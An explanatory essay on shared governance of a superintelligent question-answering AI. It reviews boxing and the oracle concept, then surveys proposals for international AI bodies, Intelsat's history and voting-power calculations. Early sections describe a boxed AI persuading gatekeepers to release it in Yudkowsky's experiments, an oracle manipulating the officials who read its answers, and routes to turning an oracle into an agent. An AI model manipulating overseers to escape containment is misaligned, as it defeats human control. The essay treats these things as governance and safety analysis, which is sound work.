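# Shared control of a superintelligent question-answering AI: designing and judging international and national bodies

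## What a question-answering AI is, and why it matters who asks

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012, *Thinking inside the box*). Researchers took up the idea because of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A superintelligent system with mistaken goals and the freedom to act could do enormous damage, and one that can only reply with text has fewer ways to do it.

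Restricting an AI to answering questions does little to constrain the people who read its answers. Whoever chooses the questions and sees the answers holds much of the system's power. Several states might therefore want to share control of an oracle (a question-answering AI) under a charter, the treaty or founding document that fixes a body's powers, votes and duties. A single state might want to place one under a national committee. No such body exists as of December 2026, and most of the evidence on how one would behave comes from analogous institutions, such as those that share nuclear material or scientific instruments. The hardest test for any design is whether the body could resist its most powerful member.

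### Oracles and systems that act

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes oracles, which answer questions, from three other kinds of system. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and pursues long-range aims without waiting for instructions. A tool, such as a spreadsheet, does not pursue goals. The boundaries are not sharp, and Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a kind of genie. (In computability theory, "oracle" has an unrelated meaning: a black box that instantly solves some mathematical problem.) Narrow oracles already exist, such as Bostrom's example of the pocket calculator, which answers only questions about arithmetic. An oracle would need a charter if it could take any question in ordinary language.

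Bostrom's main reason for preferring an oracle to a genie or a sovereign is that engineers can box it by running it on isolated hardware, with no machinery to control and only a narrow channel for text. They can also reset it after every answer, or put the same question to several differently built oracles and release an answer only if all of them agree. Boxing alone does not make the system safe. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, cites informal experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts. A superintelligence should be better at this than Yudkowsky. In a shared body, every additional official who reads the answers is another person the system could try to manipulate.

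The leading AI systems of December 2026 work as agents that call software tools, browse the web and run code on their own (Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). An oracle would therefore be a deliberate restriction, chosen against the direction of the industry. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues for this restriction. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. The system would keep no memory from one query to the next. In July 2026 the nonprofit LawZero released a mathematical safety case for a system of this type, announced as *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*.

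Researchers disagree about whether such a system can lack goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, reprints an older reply in which Yudkowsky objects that an AI needs goals just to decide how to think, that is, which knowledge to acquire and which of countless possible responses to pick as the answer. Bengio and colleagues respond with a training objective that never refers to real-world outcomes, and say that the emergence of hidden agency needs more research.

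Even if that succeeded completely, the restriction would still depend partly on the users. Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone who wanted to turn their system into an agent could feed its own outputs, together with new observations, back into the next query. Bostrom describes a shorter route, in which the user asks the oracle for step-by-step instructions that achieve what a genie would have achieved, or for the source code of a genie. A member that could ask enough questions, in any order it liked, could therefore use an answering system to get one that acts, even under a charter whose only restriction is "the system shall not act".

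### How an answer becomes power

An oracle that works exactly as its designers intended can still be misused. Bostrom made this point in 2014, calling an oracle "a source of immense power" that could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a lead large enough to dominate the world. The operator might have no legitimate claim to that power, or might not use it for the common good. Careless use could also endanger the operator. Bostrom thought much would depend on the protocol that sets which questions people ask, in what order, and how they report and pass on the answers. This is one reason he declined to rank oracles as simply safer than sovereigns. Designers could in principle build a sovereign that gives no person or group special influence, whereas an oracle always has a human operator. More recently, Yoshua Bengio, who leads LawZero's research, told Fortune (2026) that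 even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

Three questions show how text turns into power, and how differently it can do so.

Suppose a member state asks the AI which flaw in a widely used operating system would let an outsider take control of a computer running it. The answer might fit on a page, and a competent team could use it the same day to break into other people's computers or to fix the flaw. The answer is useful to an attacker only while the software's maker does not know about the flaw, so the member has a strong reason to keep it secret.

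Now suppose the question is about a drug, and the oracle returns the structure of a molecule that should stop a virus from entering human cells. The member still has to synthesise the molecule, test it in animals and then in people, win approval and build a production line, which normally takes years. Patients in other countries gain if their governments learn the structure too, although the first firm to patent it may lose a lot of money. The same chemistry might also help someone design a poison.

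A government can act on an oracle's negotiating advice almost immediately and without a laboratory. It could ask for the worst trade agreement its neighbour would still sign and the sequence of offers most likely to secure it, then make those offers. The neighbour would largely lose whatever the government gained, and might be a fellow member of the body that owns the oracle. Nothing in the definition of an oracle prevents the same government from asking how to win the next vote on the body's charter.

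Luuk offers a way to think about the difference in speed. In Luuk's account, intelligence affects the world only through knowledge and through control, which is the set of actions that somebody is able and permitted to take. Luuk modelled discovery as a search in which an agent tests hypotheses one at a time. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1, the probability that it goes straight to the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a random pick succeeds with probability r, the share of hypotheses that are productive. The chance that any given pick is productive is therefore

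π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

If productive hypotheses are very rare, an agent with β = 0.9 finds them almost nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, and the advantage cannot exceed nine times. If half of all hypotheses are productive, the agents' chances of picking a productive one are 0.95 and 0.55, and the advantage shrinks to about 1.7 times. Choosing better hypotheses does not shorten each test. When Luuk ran the model with physical tests that took 100 times as long as digital ones, an agent that always made the best choice needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

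Most of that gap follows from the test times that Luuk put in, so the simulation illustrates the argument more than it proves it. An oracle that could reliably predict the outcome of a drug trial would also shorten the wait by making some tests unnecessary. But the general point still holds, and it matters for a shared body. Equal access to answers would still favour the strongest member, because a member with laboratories, factories and a large intelligence service can get much more power from the same answer than a member without them.

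### Why rivals could agree on an oracle, and where the agreement ends

The best argument that hostile states could build such a system together comes from Armstrong. It holds that groups with incompatible values, such as libertarians, communists, nationalists, religious movements and neo-Nazis, would all write the same specification for a safe oracle, an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong writes that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi "is not relevant for safe OAI" (oracle AI). But to build an autonomous AI that it considered safe, each group would have to give the system most of its own values, and the other groups would regard the result as a disaster.

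Armstrong supports this with a rough measure of difficulty, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Human values take a much longer description than "stay confined and answer accurately", so a safe oracle should be many orders of magnitude easier to specify. Armstrong does not ask readers to take the measure literally. The estimate matters less for a shared body than its political consequence, which is that governments that distrust each other could pay for the same safety research, inspect the same box and want the same result from the inspection.

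It is not always clear what "accurately" requires, though. Bostrom observes that an oracle that accepts open-ended questions needs some way to rank the many truthful answers by how informative or appropriate they are. An oracle asked about the causes of a border war could give several true accounts that start in different years, and the two governments would care which one it gave. Bostrom also considers an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts catastrophic consequences. Its builders would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, so the specification would again depend on values. These problems are small for questions with checkable answers, such as a mathematical proof or the location of a software flaw.

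The more serious limit concerns how a shared oracle would be used. Armstrong's groups agree on what each would want from an oracle of its own, but none would want its enemies to have one that answers everything, and enemies can use a shared oracle too. The nine members of a body might all welcome the question about the antiviral drug. The member whose hospitals and power stations run on the operating system would object to the question about its flaws, unless it could see the answer first. The neighbour would object to the question about the trade talks on any terms. Rivals can therefore agree on an oracle's design without settling their disagreement about values, but they then face that disagreement with every request. Armstrong's argument gives good grounds to think that rivals could found such a body, but very little evidence either way on whether they could run it.

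### Why uranium and telescopes are imperfect models

Answers differ from the scarce and dangerous things that institutions have long shared, which matters because drafters will naturally borrow from those institutions. A reactor consumes its fuel, and a night of observing given to one team of astronomers is lost to every other team, but an answer isn't used up when someone reads it. It also can't be taken back. A body that expels a member can demand the return of the uranium it supplied, but it can't recover an answer, because copies cost almost nothing to make and nobody can make an official forget what they have read.

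Someone could also copy the system itself. A trained AI consists of model weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who copies them can run it. Armstrong lists this among the great advantages of software over brains, because a skill needs training only once and the owner can then duplicate it as often as required. For a shared body, copying is mainly a threat. Inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by weighing what remains, but a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the body might not find out until the copy was in use.

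A question-answering AI resembles a shared physical resource in some ways. Running a large model takes chips and electricity, and computing time used for one question cannot be used for another, so rules for dividing telescope time also apply to dividing questions. Inspectors can count the chips, and anyone who stole the model would need chips to run it. The comparison fails mainly after the AI has produced an answer, when members must keep it secret, share its benefits, or deal with a member leaving. On these matters, comparing the AI to a physical resource will usually make control look easier than it would be.

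### What a charter has to settle

The drafters of a charter face a series of linked decisions:

- what kind of body holds the oracle, a matter on which several proposals already exist;
- how many votes each member has, and who can veto what;
- how the body would notice a powerful member getting its way outside the vote;
- what the host country, the state on whose territory or under whose law the system and its operator sit, may and may not do;
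- which questions members may ask, including whether military ones are allowed;
- how members divide a limited number of questions;
- who sees the answers, and when;
- how to make a promise to share the benefits believable;
- who speaks for poorer countries and for states outside the body;
- what a departing member keeps;
- who watches the operator if one state holds the system alone.

An invented example body can supply the numbers needed for calculations about these decisions. It has nine founding members, including the host country, which holds 52% of the votes. It has 1,000 question slots a year. Each slot is the right to put one reviewed question to the oracle, with the computing time that question needs.

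## Choosing the kind of body

Proposals for international AI bodies differ mainly in who holds the model weights, who may use the system, and whether members must forbid rival projects. Many are named after older institutions that they only partly resemble, so their names are a poor guide to these differences. Nearly all concern building AI, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can do any intellectual work people can. They cover money, chips and security in detail but include little about who may ask the finished system what. Anyone drafting a charter for an oracle can borrow a structure from them but will have to write most of the rules on questions from scratch.

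### Owning and inspecting: the atomic plans of 1946

The idea of joint ownership goes back to March 1946, when the US government published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, argued that inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess how a government intended to use it. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving safer work to states. Inspectors would then have a much easier job, because anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules.

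Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union refused. It wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and agree on controls afterwards, whereas the United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls worked. The American sequence would have required Soviet leaders to open their territory to foreigners and give up their own bomb programme while their main rival still had the world's only bombs. They may have been unwilling to give up the programme on any terms. A UN commission endorsed the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

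A shared oracle would raise the same problem of who gives up what first. If one state already had a superintelligent system, the others would want it to hand over the weights before they stopped their own work, and that state would want them to stop first.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects the reactors and uranium that states keep, to check that none of the material goes into weapons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI counterpart that would set safety standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps inspect large data centres. An "IAEA for AI" would do a different job from a shared laboratory, though people often propose it as an alternative to one. An inspectorate checks what others hold and has no system of its own to share, so its charter needs no rules about questions or answers. (The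 IAEA does keep a reserve of reactor fuel to share, which is a small exception.) A body that owned an oracle would need inspectors to find out what its members were doing in their own data centres, so any plan that bans rival projects needs an inspectorate as well. Ho and colleagues warn that the more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get states to agree to it.

### Bodies that forbid rivals

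*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one laboratory a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would outlaw every other training run above a set amount of computation (the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations) and require cloud providers to refuse such jobs. They would restrict exports of AI chips to states that stayed out. The laboratory would be cut off from the internet and perhaps located in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and sign contracts barring them from similar projects after they left.

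MAGIC would keep the weights, and most members would join the moratorium but not the research. They would receive results, starting with scientific discoveries such as medical treatments, once the laboratory had checked that these were safe to release. This is close to an oracle body, since members would get outputs but not the system. Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain how members would decide which diseases to work on first, or what would happen if a member asked about something other than medicine.

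Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge weak points in the ban. It uses computation to measure how dangerous a model is, but better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $3 million three years later, and many more groups could afford it. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time, which would bring more and more ordinary firms under the ban.

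Enforcement is another difficulty, and it affects whether the body could resist its most powerful member. Each state would police the cloud providers on its own territory, and the other members would verify that it did. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, so most of the policing would fall to the United States, the member with the most to gain from cheating. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible.

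*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, describes a less severe monopoly. It would be a jointly owned utility with nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would buy shares, earn a return on them and ban frontier training (training the most advanced models) outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the building and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. The example body takes its nine founders and its host's 52% of votes from this design.

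Forethought's design is more detailed than most about how to treat non-member countries. A country that agreed to stop training frontier models would be "in good standing" and would get a share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the system over the internet, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused would lose all AI-related trade. For an oracle, the value of that access would depend heavily on the restrictions. Access that covered crop diseases but excluded software flaws would be useful to a farm ministry but of little use to the officials who decide whether to continue a weapons-related AI programme.

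### What happened to Intelsat

That design takes its structure from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

The United States could have built the network alone. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, which raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share offering and ordered the first satellite before any foreign government had signed up. But the US government wanted a Cold War success in developing countries, and imposing a system on them would have undermined that. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and bargained for a say in the American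 one.

In 1964 the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements setting up Intelsat, a shared satellite network. The United States got most of the votes, but in return had to agree to negotiate permanent terms later. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40% and, over several years, transferred management from the American company COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Satellites run by individual countries and regions, and later fibre-optic cables, then took away much of Intelsat's business. After the Cold War the United States had less reason to support Intelsat, and it became a private company in 2001.

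This is the best historical evidence that a dominant state will share control of an important technology and later accept a smaller share. It is also evidence that such a state will share control while it needs something from the others and lose interest when it doesn't. Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, which would strengthen the allies' position. For example, the most advanced chip factories need machines made by Dutch firms.

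The comparison with Intelsat has limits. Armed forces set up their own satellite systems, so Intelsat did not have to decide what a military member could use it for. A relay satellite only passes on what callers say, whereas an oracle gives its users knowledge they did not have. Starting with terms that favour the strongest member and renegotiating later is also much riskier with a superintelligence. In nine years of interim rule, the United States gained a large say over telephone traffic. A host that controlled the questions for nine years might no longer need the other members by the time they renegotiated.

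### Bodies that leave rivals alone

Other proposals do not involve a monopoly. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a shared European laboratory for trustworthy AI. It would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years. The founders would be European Union and European Economic Area states, with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Some teams would work in universities across the continent and others in a secure central facility.

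The plan has a useful scheme for releasing models in three classes, according to their risk. The laboratory would publish the weights of its safer models for anyone to use and license the weights of riskier ones to qualified firms. It would keep the weights of models that raised extreme security concerns and sell only the use of them, with customers sending requests and receiving outputs. A superintelligence would presumably fall into this last class, and if it could only reply, the laboratory would become an oracle body.

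Petropoulos and colleagues want member governments to set strategy and stay out of daily operations, partly because a government with influence over programme funding might favour its own industries. That is sensible for a research laboratory, but in an oracle body, deciding whether to accept a question would look like a daily operation, and it is the decision governments would most want to control. A charter that copied this division of labour would give enormous power to the staff who handle requests.

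The third of the four bodies that Ho and colleagues outline is an access partnership called a Frontier AI Collaborative. It resembles Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines in bulk for poorer countries. The Collaborative could build models or contract with AI companies for access to theirs, then offer access at fair prices to countries that the market serves badly. It could also reserve access for states that accept limits on their own AI, and use its systems to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would do much for development in countries that lack the infrastructure and training to use it.

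A partnership that rents its system would also depend on the supplier and the supplier's government. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A partnership of fifty states that had rented either model would have had nothing to offer its members during the suspension.

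*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model based on private ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world would buy shares, and the host country would promise not to seize the company or tax it punitively. The model's main attraction is that much of it already exists. Investors trust property law more than they would trust a new treaty body, and foreign elites with money in the company would have a reason not to sabotage it. Bostrom also argues that the model would be fairer than a project nationalised by the United States, which would exclude about 96% of humanity. He estimates that the nationalised project would have a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, of about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership.

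Those figures measure ownership and influence through shares, which give a shareholder dividends and a vote at the annual meeting but no right to question the oracle. The company would choose its products and customers, and Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict sales to foreigners for security reasons. If that happened, a foreign government that owned 15% of the company could profit from the oracle without being allowed to use it. Open investment is therefore a good way to spread the money, but it doesn't share control of an oracle well unless a separate agreement covers access.

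### Coalitions without the United States or China

Several recent plans avoid the problem of a dominant member by excluding the most powerful state. Abecassis and colleagues propose that "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that face a choice between depending on foreign systems and falling behind without them, pool computing, data and researchers to build competitive models of their own. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This is weaker evidence of available talent than it seems, because the figure includes foreign-born researchers who now work for American companies and may not want to leave.

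In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) works out what it would take to match the leading companies, and offers the result both as a plan and as a possible proof that it can't be done. The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because of their security ties to Washington. The project would need about three million advanced chips and roughly $500 billion over four years, which is about ten times the yearly cost that Petropoulos and colleagues estimated for a European laboratory. Members would commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance, so that a member that left could not take its contribution back. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access of a slightly lower grade, but would not get full votes.

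Brookings is more cautious. It argues that no coalition of middle powers can match American spending, and expects five companies alone to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. It recommends pooling enough capacity to keep some bargaining power, focusing on industrial uses such as robotics and power grids. If Brookings is right, a middle-power body could govern itself more equally than any of the alternatives but would probably not hold a superintelligence. It could also face outside pressure, since both Leicht and Brookings expect Washington to try to stop such a coalition or tempt its members away, for instance with better access to chips.

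### The case for and against a joint project

Forethought tentatively favours an international project over a purely American one, arguing that it would be more legitimate and would make it harder for any single country to use AI to establish a dictatorship. The project would also have a larger lead over competitors, giving its developers time to pause if something went wrong. In the same note, Forethought worries that the project would concentrate power more than several regulated companies would. Both claims can be true because they compare the project with different alternatives. Someone who expects the American government to take over AI development anyway should see a nine-member project as dividing power. Someone who expects five or six companies to keep competing should see it as concentrating power and creating a single target for anyone who wants to capture it.

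Slowness is another common complaint. Bostrom thinks that treaties would take too long to negotiate and that many governments would struggle to find the money. Intelsat's founders avoided a long initial negotiation by starting with a small group and a temporary deal, and they had a satellite in orbit about a year after signing. The permanent deal took another four years to negotiate and bring into force. How much slowness matters depends on whether the body has rivals. A body with an effective monopoly can spend six months deciding whether a question is safe. If it has rivals, one of them may answer the question in that time.

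Joint projects could also spread dangerous knowledge. Bostrom points out that staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would make espionage hard to prevent. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that even leaked safety research could do harm, since a method for making a small, well-understood system more capable might make the largest existing models far more powerful. An oracle body can reduce this risk by employing few builders and giving members only answers. This protects the weights and methods, but it doesn't stop a dangerous answer from spreading.

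The worry that a shared laboratory distracts governments from binding limits is harder to assess. A laboratory brings contracts, jobs and publicity for ministers, while a limit on AI development brings mostly burdens, so governments may well fund the first and put off the second. Supporters can reply, as Ho and colleagues suggest, that access to a shared system is one of the few rewards available for accepting limits. That reply works for Forethought's utility, which makes access conditional on giving up frontier training, but not for the European laboratory, which does not require anyone to give up anything.

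Some people would rather ban superintelligence altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, organised a statement calling for a ban until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely. A complete ban would be simpler to police than a monopoly, for the reason the Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave in 1946: inspectors who found a large training run anywhere would know it was illegal. MAGIC, which allows a single exception, keeps most of that advantage. But the exception creates something worth seizing, and the state best placed to seize it would have the strongest reason to insist on the exception. Supporters of the exception can answer that states would have little reason to stay in a ban that brought them no benefits, and that if one state cheated, the others would have nothing to respond with.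 Governments confident of enforcing a total ban would have little need for a shared oracle. The case for a shared oracle is strongest if governments expect somebody to build a superintelligence anyway.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have not come close to creating any of the jointly owned bodies. On 9 November 2026, leaders meeting in Paris and by video agreed to the Paris Call, which Government.nl published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's text lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories commit to a common framework for testing advanced models and a public repository of non-sensitive test results. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris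 Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

Discussion has moved far from shared control, as OpenAI's changing position shows. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like an IAEA, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. The declaration the company signed in 2026 recognises the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" in sharing reports of serious incidents.

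Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), the framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Such a framework is much nearer to an inspectorate than to a shared system. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, which would be a modest version of the access partnership.

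Meanwhile, the two leading AI powers are gathering separate groups. Brookings counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American initiative on secure supply chains for AI, and 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. Kazakhstan joined both. A draft letter from the US State Department, which Reuters obtained in August, would tell governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If Washington adopted that position, it could use it against a middle-power oracle body as easily as against a Chinese one, so founders would need to settle the matter with the United States before signing anything.

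The table matches each form of body to the aim it serves best. The column on who may ask questions is partly inference, since most proposals were not written with an oracle in mind.

| Main aim | Form | Who holds the weights | Who may ask | Rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a race | Exclusive project (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The body | Its own staff; members get vetted results | Banned |
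| Share control while keeping the leading state involved | Jointly owned utility (Forethought) | Founders, each with an encrypted part | Members; compliant outsiders, with restrictions | Banned for members; outsiders lose benefits |
| Advance research and regional industry | Shared laboratory (Petropoulos and colleagues) | The laboratory, which releases or licenses safer models | Staff and, for the riskiest models, approved customers | Allowed |
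| Reach countries that the market serves badly | Access partnership (Ho and colleagues) | The partnership or its supplier | Member and recipient countries | Allowed |
| Spread profits quickly under existing law | Widely held company (Bostrom) | The company | Customers, within the host's law | Allowed, unless governments choose a monopoly |
| Avoid dependence on the United States and China | Middle-power coalition (Leicht) | The coalition's company | Members, then outsiders who pay | Allowed |
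| Check that states keep agreed limits | Inspectorate (Ho and colleagues) | States and companies | Nobody, since it runs no shared system | Allowed within the limits |

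## Setting vote shares and vetoes

A member's power depends on both its share of the votes and how many votes the charter requires for a decision. In the nine-member example body, the host holds 52% of the votes, so it would decide every simple-majority vote however the other eight members voted. Drafters therefore have to choose the threshold together with the shares, and decide whether to set it in votes, members or both.

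### The main voting rules

The simplest rule gives each state one vote. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses this rule, and its Council takes most decisions by simple majority, although richer members pay much more of the budget. Under weighted voting, members hold unequal numbers of votes, usually because they pay or use different amounts. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives more votes to larger economies.

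A supermajority is any required share above one half, such as two thirds. A double majority requires a proposal to pass two separate counts. In the Council of the European Union, for instance, most laws need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population.

A veto lets one member stop a decision alone. A charter can grant vetoes to named members, as the United Nations Charter does for five members of the Security Council. It can also create a veto indirectly, by setting the voting threshold so high that the other members cannot reach it without the largest member's votes.

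Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which describes itself as a rough research note, cites a study of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely than others to require unanimity. An oracle body would be both small and concerned with security, so its founders will probably find unanimity attractive. Unanimity makes joining safer because no member can be outvoted, but it also lets any member block any decision.

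### Measuring voting power

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote changes a result. To calculate it, one lists every coalition with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to a coalition that would lose without it. If member i is critical to ηᵢ coalitions, its index is that number divided by the total for all members:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ).

Suppose that A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51. Three coalitions can pass it: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical to all of them, while B and C are each critical only when joining A without the other. The members are critical 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 times in total, so A has 60% of the power and B and C have 20% each, even though B has 49 times as many votes as C.

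A member can even have votes but no power. This happened to Luxembourg in the early years of what is now the Council of the European Union. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed twelve votes to pass. Because every other member had an even number of votes, their votes could never add up to exactly eleven, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

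Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the index for the IMF's Board of Governors, on which all 191 member countries sit. The United States holds 16.49% of the votes. At a 50% threshold it has 23.26% of the power, while Japan, with 6.14% of the votes, has 5.54%. Raising the threshold to 58% would reduce the United States' share of the power to 16.94%, close to its share of the votes. Changing a threshold is usually easier than changing vote shares, which governments tie to money and status.

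The IMF requires 85% of the vote for its most important decisions, including changes to its charter and to members' shares. At that threshold, Petróczy found the same index value, 2.91%, for the United States, Japan, China and Germany. This looks absurd, because only the United States can block such a decision alone, as all the other members together hold 83.51%. Japan and China together hold about 12.2% and would need a third country, such as Germany, to block a decision. The index does not reflect this difference because nearly every coalition that reaches 85% only just reaches it, so losing Japan would defeat the proposal just as losing the United States would.

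Anyone judging a charter should ask for each member's voting-power index and the size of the smallest group that can block a decision. The index assumes that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. But close allies don't vote independently, and a powerful member may get what it wants without a vote.

### Two kinds of veto

The United States can veto major policy decisions at the IMF as long as it holds more than 15% of the votes, and it now holds about one and a half percentage points more than that. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes how the United States chose to let its voting share fall over time, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment, while keeping enough votes to preserve its veto.

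The UN Security Council gives a veto to five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), regardless of vote share. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. According to Forethought's overview, the permanent members insisted on the veto and the other countries on the nine-vote minimum. If abstentions are ignored, each permanent member has 16.7% of the voting power, as measured by the Banzhaf index, and each of the ten other members has 1.7%. Removing a permanent member's veto would require amending the UN Charter, which that member could block.

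One advantage of tying vetoes to vote share in an oracle body is that a member's veto can lapse as other members grow. This happens only if the shares are revised, and members with large shares are slow to revise them. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, yet China has only 6.08% of IMF votes. Dissatisfaction with its IMF vote share was widely seen as one reason China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds 26.4% of the votes. The bank's most important decisions require 75%, so China gave itself the same kind of veto that the United States has at the IMF.

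### How Intelsat balanced a dominant member

The details of a voting formula can matter a great deal. Intelsat's founders weighted votes by expected telephone traffic. According to Forethought, they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%. The treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61.0%. The treaty limited later members to 17% of the votes in total and cut everyone else's share in proportion to make room for them. The American share could therefore not fall below 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, a result close to Forethought's figure of 50.5%. (Starting from 60.1% would have given 49.9% and no guaranteed majority.)

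The United States could win any ordinary vote, though it could not hold a valid meeting without members who had another 8.5% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 points from others. The founders' original shares show which allies could supply them:

- The United Kingdom had 8.4%, and France and Germany had 6.1% each. Britain and either of the other two could provide the 12.5 points, but France and Germany together had only 12.2.
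- The European members together had 30.5%. If they all refused, Canada, Australia and Japan could offer only 8.5 points, so Europe could block.
- No single ally could block anything.

If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the votes needed in addition to those of the United States fell to 8.5 points for some decisions, including certain budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan had 3.75%, 2.75% and 2.0%, a total of exactly 8.5%, so the United States and those three countries could then overrule all of Europe. Forethought notes that the United States had demanded their inclusion in the negotiations as a counterweight to the European bloc. Britain had 8.4%, slightly too little to provide the needed votes by itself.

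Admitting new members changed this balance again. If they took up their full 17%, the three countries' combined share would fall to about 7.1%, which would no longer be enough. But the United States and the new members could then pass everything, including decisions that needed 12.5 points, even if every other founder objected. An ally would have missed this if it had checked only its initial voting power.

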